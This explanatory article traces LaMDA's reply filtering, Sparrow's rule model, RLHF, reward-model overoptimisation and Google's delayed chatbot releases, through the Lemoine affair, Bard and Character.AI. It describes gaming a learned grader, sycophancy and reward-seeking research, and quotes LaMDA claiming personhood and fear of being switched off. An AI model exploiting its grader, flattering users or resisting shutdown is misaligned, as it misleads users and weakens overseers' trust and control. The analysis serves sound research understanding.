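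Sparrow's developers collected two kinds of judgment. In one task, people chose the best of several replies. In the other, they received a single rule, tried to make the chatbot break it, and reported whether it had. LaMDA's developers had merged all their rules into one safety label, but Sparrow's rule model estimated a separate probability of violation for each rule.

To answer a message, Sparrow wrote eight candidates, four from memory and four using search results. It scored each one by

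score = σ(R − R_average) × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n),

where R is the preference score, R_average is a typical preference score, and each p is the probability that the reply follows one of the n rules. Choosing the best candidate also settled whether to search, because the winner might or might not use evidence.

This formula penalises a single broken rule less than LaMDA's threshold does. Suppose there are 23 rules, and a reply has a 99% chance of following each of the first 22 but a 1% chance of following the last. Its rule score is 0.81, compared with 0.99 for a reply that is 99% likely to follow each rule. If people prefer the first reply, so that its R is one point above average, its total score is 0.73 × 0.81 = 0.59. A reply with average R that is 99% likely to follow each rule scores 0.50 × 0.99 = 0.50, so the first reply ranks higher. LaMDA's system would have dropped the first reply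 before comparing quality, provided its discriminator recognised the violation.

Sparrow also used both kinds of judgment as rewards in reinforcement learning. When the researchers rewarded only what people preferred, people liked the chatbot's responses more, but it broke more rules. Adding the rule model and hostile questions to its training reduced the violations.

The version of Sparrow that combined reinforcement learning with choosing among eight candidate replies did best, both on people's preferences and on resisting attempts to make it break rules. It broke the targeted rule in 8% of the conversations where people tried to make it do so. LaMDA's 4.8% is not comparable, because it refers to single replies and a different set of rules. When Sparrow gave evidence for a factual answer, raters found the answer plausible and supported by that evidence 78% of the time.

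Some rules hardly benefited, including those on stereotypes, insults, and medical and legal advice. The researchers had collected less data on these subjects to protect the participants' well-being. They also suspect that Sparrow could often find a web page that seemed to justify giving medical advice. Evidence and rules can therefore conflict, and LaMDA's separate scores for safety and groundedness would have allowed the same conflict.

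### When a better score means a worse reply

Both methods depend on a learned scorer that only approximates human judgment. Optimizing too hard for the score leads to replies that the scorer overrates. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022).

Asking people to judge enough replies would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a large reward model, which they called the gold model, as a stand-in for human opinion. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to reproduce its choices, and then optimised a language model against the smaller models. As the optimisation continued, the gold model's scores for the replies rose at first and later fell.

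With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed these formulas:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.25 in the first formula, the true score is 0.90 with 16 candidates, peaks at 1.00 with about 150, and falls to 0.66 by 60,000, although the small reward model's score would then be at its highest. Gao and colleagues worked out the formula from experiments with up to 1,000 candidates, then correctly predicted the results for 60,000.

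Part of this problem is random error in the scores. If half the variation in scores comes from random error, replies that score two points above the mean are, on average, only one point better than it. In the simplest case, this makes progress slower than it looks but never reverses it. Since the gold score fell, the language model must also have been producing replies that the reward model systematically scored too high.

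Larger reward models and more training data both helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than guessing, whatever their size. Reinforcement learning drifted much further from the starting model than best-of-n for the same improvement, but reached a higher peak in true quality. Penalizing this drift did not raise the peak, and in these experiments it had much the same effect as stopping early.

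Anthropic saw the same problem with real human preferences. Bai and colleagues split their data in half, trained a preference model on each half, and used only one as the reward. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the one used as the reward gave the assistant higher scores than the other did. To address this, the company collected fresh comparisons from its newest models and retrained about once a week. Research cited in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) found that combining several reward models reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

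Meena may have been an early example of choosing from too many candidates, since its replies made less sense with 400 than with 20. LaMDA's discriminators were probably a better guide to quality than Meena's own probabilities, but the developers did not publish a test with different numbers of candidates, so people outside Google can't tell how close LaMDA came to the best number.

### How the methods merged

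Later developers found ways to get the benefit of selection without repeating it for every reply. Meta did this in 2023 with Llama 2, a family of downloadable models, using a method called rejection sampling. Meta generated several answers to each prompt with its largest model, selected the best with a reward model, and fine-tuned on the selected answers. It trained the early chat versions this way and added PPO only in the last one.

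In 2024, Google DeepMind went further with BOND, short for "best-of-n distillation". It trains a model so that a single reply is as good as the best of n. Since the probabilities that best-of-n would produce are known, they can serve as a target:

target probability of a reply = n × uⁿ⁻¹ × original probability.

Here u is again the reply's position in the line from worst to best. With training, the developer's computers generate the many candidates beforehand rather than during the user's conversation.

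LaMDA had a simpler version of this step. Its developers used the discriminators to pick 800,000 turns of dialogue out of 2.5 million, then fine-tuned on them. Keeping about a third of the turns is mild selection, a divergence of log(2.5/0.8) = 1.14 nats from the original dialogue. The main difference is that people had written LaMDA's turns, while Llama 2 was fine-tuned on its own best answers. LaMDA's developers therefore could not reinforce the model's own responses, whether those were clever or scored well only because of the discriminators' errors.

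Another method removes the separate reward model. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), a survey, describes direct preference optimisation, or DPO, as a standard alternative to RLHF for models with downloadable weights. DPO trains the model directly on pairs of answers, using

loss = −log σ(β log(π(better) / π₀(better)) − β log(π(worse) / π₀(worse))).

DPO's loss has the same form as the reward model's loss, but the reward is how much more likely the model has become to write the answer. DPO is much easier to run, but it does not solve over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods.

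Anthropic's Constitutional AI, which the survey also covers, returns to written rules. The model criticises and revises its own replies according to a list of principles, and the results become training data. This reduces the need for human labels but makes the model's behaviour depend on how good the principles are. LaMDA's safety objectives were a similar list, but people had to apply them to replies one at a time.

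The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls RLHF the principal method for fine-tuning AI models, and Google adopted it for Bard. The report also warns that human approval is a flawed guide to good behaviour. Models trained with RLHF sometimes flatter users or agree with their mistakes, which is known as sycophancy. Companies still use safety filters alongside RLHF, so LaMDA's practice of checking a reply before showing it has survived, although RLHF replaced the rest of its method.

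### Learning to please the grader

Reinforcement learning may also teach a model to pursue whatever earns a high score from its grader, a tendency known as reward-seeking. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied this tendency with researchers at OpenAI in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. Their work included model organisms, which are models trained to have a trait that researchers want to study, and experiments in which completing a task conflicted with being honest.

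A model that seeks reward could behave well as long as its grader rewards good behaviour. But it might behave differently when it predicts that the grader will reward something else, or when it finds a way to get a high score without doing the task.

Selection at reply time avoids this kind of training pressure because a high score does not change the network. If the discriminator wrongly gives a bad candidate the highest score, the user sees that reply, but LaMDA does not become more likely to write similar ones. The cap on best-of-n also helps, because replies that exploit the discriminator's errors remain rare if the model would almost never generate them.

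LaMDA was not completely free of this pressure. The same network wrote the replies and predicted the ratings, so it contained detailed information about what its judges liked. Its training did little to make it use that information when writing, because the loss on rated examples covered only the rating. The 800,000 selected turns did push its writing towards what the discriminators scored highly, but only through examples of human conversation.

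Selection can still favor flattery if raters tend to approve of it, because the discriminator learns to score it highly and the system then picks the most flattering candidate. The user would find it hard to tell this system from a chatbot that had learned to flatter. A developer could correct the flattery by changing the scorer, without retraining the network that wrote the replies. That advantage disappears once the developer trains the model on its own highest-scoring answers, as Meta did with Llama 2, because the network then learns the scorer's mistakes.

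## Why did Google hold the chatbots back, and what happened in public use?

Google published papers on both chatbots but never released Meena, and for two years its executives turned down requests to let the public try LaMDA. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Less than four months later, people in the US and UK could join a waiting list for Bard, a Google chatbot that ran on a version of LaMDA.

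### The requests and the refusals

The most detailed account is a March 2023 Wall Street Journal article, *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, which Fox Business republished. Much of it relies on unnamed people who knew about the decisions. Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at YouTube, started Meena as a side project in about 2018. Some colleagues were nervous because of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft had withdrawn in 2016 after users goaded it into supporting Hitler.

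When the Meena paper came out in 2020, the team wanted to release the chatbot as well, at least to a limited group. OpenAI had recently done this with its language model GPT-2, giving researchers a version while initially holding it back from the public. Google's leaders refused, saying Meena did not meet the company's AI principles on safety and fairness. This account comes from Gaurav Nemade, who co-wrote the Meena paper and was a product manager on the chatbot until 2020.

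Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the Transformer, then joined the project, which became LaMDA. He and De Freitas asked Google to give outside researchers access to LaMDA, to build it into Google Assistant, and later to offer a public demo. More than 500 million people a month were using Assistant, mainly for simple jobs such as checking the weather. The Assistant team experimented with LaMDA, but executives would not approve a public demo. Instead, at a conference in May 2021, Google presented two prerecorded conversations that researchers had prepared days earlier.

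Pichai asked the two men to stay but did not promise to release the chatbot. They left in late 2021 and founded Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI.

The executives cited the seven principles from 2018, which also supplied much of the wording of LaMDA's safety objectives. These are general commitments with no pass mark, so outsiders cannot check whether Meena failed them. But the objection was reasonable on the published evidence, because Meena's developers had published no measure of its safety. The LaMDA paper did include such measures. The refusals may well have pushed the research toward measuring safety, but better scores did not lead to a release either.

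### Why did Google refuse?

Google has said it held the chatbots back because they were not good enough. A spokesman told the Journal that a big gap separated a research prototype from a product that people could safely use every day. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2025 that Google looked at chatbots from the perspective of search, where the aim is to be right every time. He said the models made things up too often and could also be offensive.

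Pichai has given similar reasons. In October 2025 he said that the internal chatbot had still had many problems and that Google might have launched it a few months later, according to NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too*. In April 2026 he called the internal version of LaMDA "a lot more toxic", the marketing news site PPC Land reported.

LaMDA's test results support the complaint about accuracy. Even after full fine-tuning, about 27% of the replies in which it made claims about the world failed the groundedness test. The complaint about toxicity is harder to check, because Pichai gave no figures and did not say which version he had used. Both men were also speaking years later, when they had good reason to present the delay as prudent.

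Another explanation is that Google had more to lose than its competitors. At a staff meeting in December 2022, an employee asked whether the company had missed an opportunity with LaMDA. Dean answered that Google had to act "more conservatively than a small startup" because of the "reputational risk", according to Entrepreneur, which cites CNBC. Gizmodo reports that Pichai made the same argument at the meeting, and City AM's *Google boss Pichai admits OpenAI won the first round* reports that he repeated it in 2025. In *Google Origins and AI Futures*, Google co-founder Brin (2025) told a Stanford audience that the company had been "too scared" to offer people chatbots because they "say dumb things".

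The risk to Google's reputation came largely from the chatbots' defects, but it helps explain why Google held them back while OpenAI released a system that also invented facts. Most people had never heard of OpenAI and were not used to trusting its answers.

A less flattering possibility is that Google was protecting its search business. Current and former employees told the Journal that executives worried public demos could hurt the company's reputation and its search advertising, which brought in most of Alphabet's nearly $283 billion of revenue in 2022. The executives may have feared that a chatbot's mistakes would make people trust Google less, or that a chatbot that worked well would replace searches and the ads that appear beside them.

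In April 2023, Pichai said that chatbots did not threaten search and that the opportunity was bigger than before. A columnist at Fortune (2023) was doubtful, because a company with 93% of the search market has little to gain and a lot to lose. That market share gave Google a motive for delay, but nobody named in these accounts says that it refused to release a chatbot to protect its advertising.

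Google also seems to have underestimated its chatbots. Dean told Patel that the company did not appreciate how useful they could be for things people wouldn't ask a search engine, such as summarising a text or drafting a note to a vet. Many employees had chatted with Meena over lunch during the pandemic, which was a sign of demand. Brin says that Google did not take the Transformer seriously enough after publishing it in 2017 and invested too little in computing power. When Patel asked whether Google should have kept the Transformer secret, Shazeer replied that it probably needed to see the size of the opportunity, often through what other companies were doing. But he and De Freitas had told colleagues years earlier that chatbots would change how people searched the internet and used computers, and the company's leaders had heard this argument without being persuaded.

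These explanations are compatible, and the events after ChatGPT's release suggest how much each mattered. Google announced Bard 68 days after ChatGPT came out. If defects had been the only obstacle, it would have waited until it had fixed them. Google told the Journal that it often reassessed its conditions for releasing products, and that given the excitement about chatbots, it wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect. The technology had not become reliable in those ten weeks, but Google had much more to lose by waiting. It did have a quality standard, but that standard evidently depended on what competitors were doing.

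### AI Test Kitchen

The first version of LaMDA that the public could use was much more limited than a general chatbot. Google announced the AI Test Kitchen app in May 2022, when only employees could use it, and began accepting sign-ups from people in the US that August. The app offered three demonstrations:

- In "Imagine It", users named a place, and LaMDA described it and suggested ways to explore the scene further.
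- In "List It", they entered a goal, such as planting a vegetable garden, and LaMDA broke it down into smaller tasks.
- In "Talk About It", they could have an open-ended conversation, but only about dogs.

Google described several protections when it opened the app. Filters checked for words and phrases that broke Google's policies on sexual, hateful, violent or illegal content and on personal information. Other techniques kept conversations on topic, and Google's own testers had looked for weaknesses before the launch. Google said these measures had reduced the risk but not eliminated it. It also warned that LaMDA sometimes failed to answer messages that mentioned identity groups, because it had difficulty distinguishing harmless messages from hostile ones.

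The app's narrow tasks were also a safeguard. In the research project, people trying to provoke LaMDA could raise any subject, but the app would steer anyone who brought up politics in the dog conversation back to dogs. Good behaviour in the app was therefore weak evidence of how LaMDA would behave in open conversation.

Google added a limited image generator to AI Test Kitchen in November 2022. In August 2023 it withdrew the app from the app stores and moved the project to the web. PPC Land reports that Pichai has since described LaMDA as essentially the same product idea as ChatGPT, and AI Test Kitchen as its public form. That may be true of the internal chatbot, but people flocked to ChatGPT because they could ask it for almost anything, which the app did not allow.

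### The Lemoine affair

After Google announced the app but before it opened to the public, a Google engineer named Blake Lemoine claimed that LaMDA was sentient. His work had included testing whether LaMDA produced discriminatory or hateful language. During these conversations, he also asked it about religion, moral values and its own identity, and its answers persuaded him that it could think and feel like a child of seven to nine (Fortune, 2022).

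Lemoine took his claim to Google executives, who rejected it, and the company put him on paid leave. The Washington Post published the story on 11 June 2022. Google said its ethicists and technologists had reviewed his evidence and found it did not support his conclusion. It dismissed him on 22 July for breaking its employment and data-security policies and called his claims "wholly unfounded".

Most experts who commented agreed with Google that LaMDA was not sentient. The psychologist Gary Marcus rejected the idea outright, and Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta, said that networks of this kind were not powerful enough for true intelligence. The writer Brian Christian saw in the claim an example of the ELIZA effect, the tendency to attribute understanding to a program that produces human-sounding text. Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher who had left Google in a dispute over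 a paper on the risks of language models, blamed hype from researchers and the media. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, however, argued that some uncertainty was appropriate because there are no precise, agreed criteria for consciousness.

Lemoine's evidence was weak regardless of which theory of consciousness is right. LaMDA had learned to imitate text written by people, who say they have feelings because they do, so it would probably produce similar statements whether or not it felt anything.

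Lemoine told the Journal that Google had considered releasing a version of LaMDA at its May 2022 conference, but decided against it when his conclusions caused controversy inside the company. Nobody else in the article confirms this, and he cannot have been the reason for the refusals in 2020 and 2021.

### What LaMDA said about itself

The LaMDA paper had warned in January 2022 that people might treat such systems as if they had human personalities. Yet its two main safeguards apparently did not cover what LaMDA said about itself. This is an inference from the instructions that Thoppilan and colleagues published, and Google has not described the affair this way.

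The safety objectives had no rule against claiming to be a person or to have feelings. The groundedness check exempted claims about LaMDA's own persona, so it would not have tested these. Crowdworkers could still have marked such a claim as not sensible, since false statements failed that test. But the fine-tuned model described having bullied a girl in first grade, so the sensibleness rating did not reliably prevent invented experiences. The ranking formula might even have favoured claims to have feelings, because a reply such as "I am afraid of being switched off" is specific and surprising.

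The transcript Lemoine published, *Is LaMDA Sentient?*, fits this inference. He begins by saying he assumes LaMDA would like more people at Google to know that it is sentient. LaMDA agrees and says it wants everyone to understand that it is a person. Later it describes a deep fear of being turned off, which it compares to death. These claims LaMDA makes about itself break none of the published safety rules, and a search engine could not have shown whether they were true.

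Some of LaMDA's claims were plainly false. When Lemoine asked what gave it joy, LaMDA mentioned spending time with friends and family. Lemoine had noticed that it told stories about things it had never done, such as being in a classroom, and asked why. LaMDA answered that it was trying to empathise. The persona exemption would have covered both claims.

The transcript cannot show that a rule about self-description would have prevented the affair. Lemoine and a colleague edited it together from several conversations, some of their questions were leading, and it is not clear which version of LaMDA they used or which filters were running. A complete ban on invented experience would also have stopped LaMDA from playing Pluto or Mount Everest, though a narrower rule could have applied only when it had no assigned role. DeepMind's Sparrow, which came out that September, had a rule against claiming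 to have feelings.

### Bard

Google announced Bard on 6 February 2023, the day before Microsoft presented a version of its Bing search engine that used OpenAI's technology. In an advertisement for Bard, someone asks which discoveries by the James Webb Space Telescope they could tell a nine-year-old about. One of Bard's answers was that the telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside our solar system, but astronomers had photographed one with the Very Large Telescope in Chile in 2004. Reuters reported the mistake on 8 February, and Alphabet's market value fell by about $100 billion that day.

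The mistake may have come from a misread source. In September 2022, NASA announced that astronomers had used the Webb telescope to take a direct image of such a planet for the first time. A careless summary could easily turn Webb's first such image into the first by any telescope. LaMDA's developers had warned that it could misreport what its sources contained. Google could have found the error with a quick search, but it published the advertisement without correcting it.

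The demonstration was also "demoralizing" inside the company, according to Mollman (2023), who reports that employees questioned Pichai and Bard's product lead, Jack Krawczyk, about their plans at a staff meeting in early March. The Journal noted that Microsoft's preview of Bing also contained factual errors. People who had used tools based on LaMDA told the newspaper that the tools sometimes recommended nonexistent restaurants.

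Some employees thought Bard was not ready. In April 2023, Bloomberg reported that one tester had called it a pathological liar and that another had warned that its advice on scuba diving could lead to serious injury or death. Tech.co's *Google Reportedly Overruled a Risk Assessment to Launch Bard AI* covers Bloomberg's most serious allegation, that Jen Gennai, who led the team responsible for reviewing AI products, had overruled an assessment that Bard could cause harm. Gennai replied that she had added to the list of risks and passed it to senior leaders, who approved a limited, experimental launch. Other employees thought Google was moving too slowly, and CBS News' *Is artificial intelligence advancing too quickly?* reports that a few had quit, some of them for that reason.

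Bard opened on 21 March 2023 with what Google called a lightweight version of LaMDA. For many questions, users could choose between a few drafts, including candidates that LaMDA's ranking system would have hidden. Google also limited the length of conversations and added a "Google it" button for checking answers with an ordinary search. Murray (2023) quotes Pichai's admission that Bard invented facts and that "no one in the field has yet solved the hallucination problem". The search button was a sensible precaution, but it left some of the checking to users, whereas LaMDA's research step was supposed to happen before they saw a reply.

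In an overview of Bard, Google listed reinforcement learning from human feedback among the methods it used to improve the chatbot, but it did not explain how much of LaMDA's filter, ranking formula or research step remained. Although Bard was built on a LaMDA model, its mistakes therefore can't show how well the full method in the paper would have worked.

On 10 May, 50 days after the public launch, Google announced that Bard had moved from LaMDA to PaLM 2, a newer and more capable language model that was not built specifically for conversation. Google renamed the chatbot Gemini in February 2024, after the family of models that had by then replaced PaLM 2.

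### Character.AI

De Freitas and Shazeer released a chatbot to the public before Google did. They opened a test version of Character.AI on 16 September 2022, about eleven weeks before ChatGPT's release. Users could create a character by writing a description and a greeting, then publish it for others to talk to. Many characters imitated celebrities or figures from fiction. In a video posted in January 2023, which the Journal quotes, Shazeer said they had decided they would "have more luck launching stuff as a startup".

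Investors valued Character.AI at about $1 billion in March 2023, and by January 2024 it had 3.5 million visitors a day, most of them aged 16 to 30. In August 2024, Google rehired Shazeer and licensed the company's technology in a deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion. He helped lead Gemini's development until June 2026, when he left for OpenAI, according to Haranas (2026), *OpenAI Hires Google Gemini AI Guru*.

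By the time of the Google deal, two children who had used Character.AI heavily had died by suicide. Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old in Colorado, died in November 2023 after confiding suicidal thoughts to one of its chatbots. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died in February 2024 after becoming emotionally attached to another chatbot over several months. His mother sued in October 2024, claiming that the service lacked proper safeguards and had an addictive design. Two families in Texas sued that December, alleging that a chatbot had introduced a 17-year-old to self-harm and had compared limits on his screen time to abuse that might drive someone to murder.

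The Florida lawsuit also named Google, partly because the founders had developed their technology at the company. Google responded that the companies were separate and that it had not designed or managed the app. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the case to continue, including claims against Google. In January 2026 the two companies agreed to settle this lawsuit and several related ones on terms they did not disclose, so no court decided whether the chatbots had caused the deaths.

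In December 2024, Character.AI introduced a separate model for users under 18, filters on both their messages and the replies, and a notice after an hour of continuous use. From 25 November 2025, it barred under-18s from chatting with its characters. New lawsuits still followed, from Kentucky in January 2026 over alleged harm to children and from Pennsylvania in May over characters that posed as licensed doctors.

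These cases involve a user's growing dependence on a chatbot, a danger that LaMDA's safety ratings could not detect because they covered one reply at a time. The cases do not test LaMDA's method, because Character.AI was a different product with its own models, and its users wrote the characters and rated replies from one to four stars.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, citing high costs, possible liability from lawsuits and pressure from regulators. It had agreed to sell some of its assets to Disney for $20 million. Dozens of state attorneys general intervened to protect users' data, which included private conversations with the chatbots. In early December the company announced that an auction of its platform had ended with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval. It said the service would keep running and that the accounts and data of users under 18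 would not pass to the buyer.
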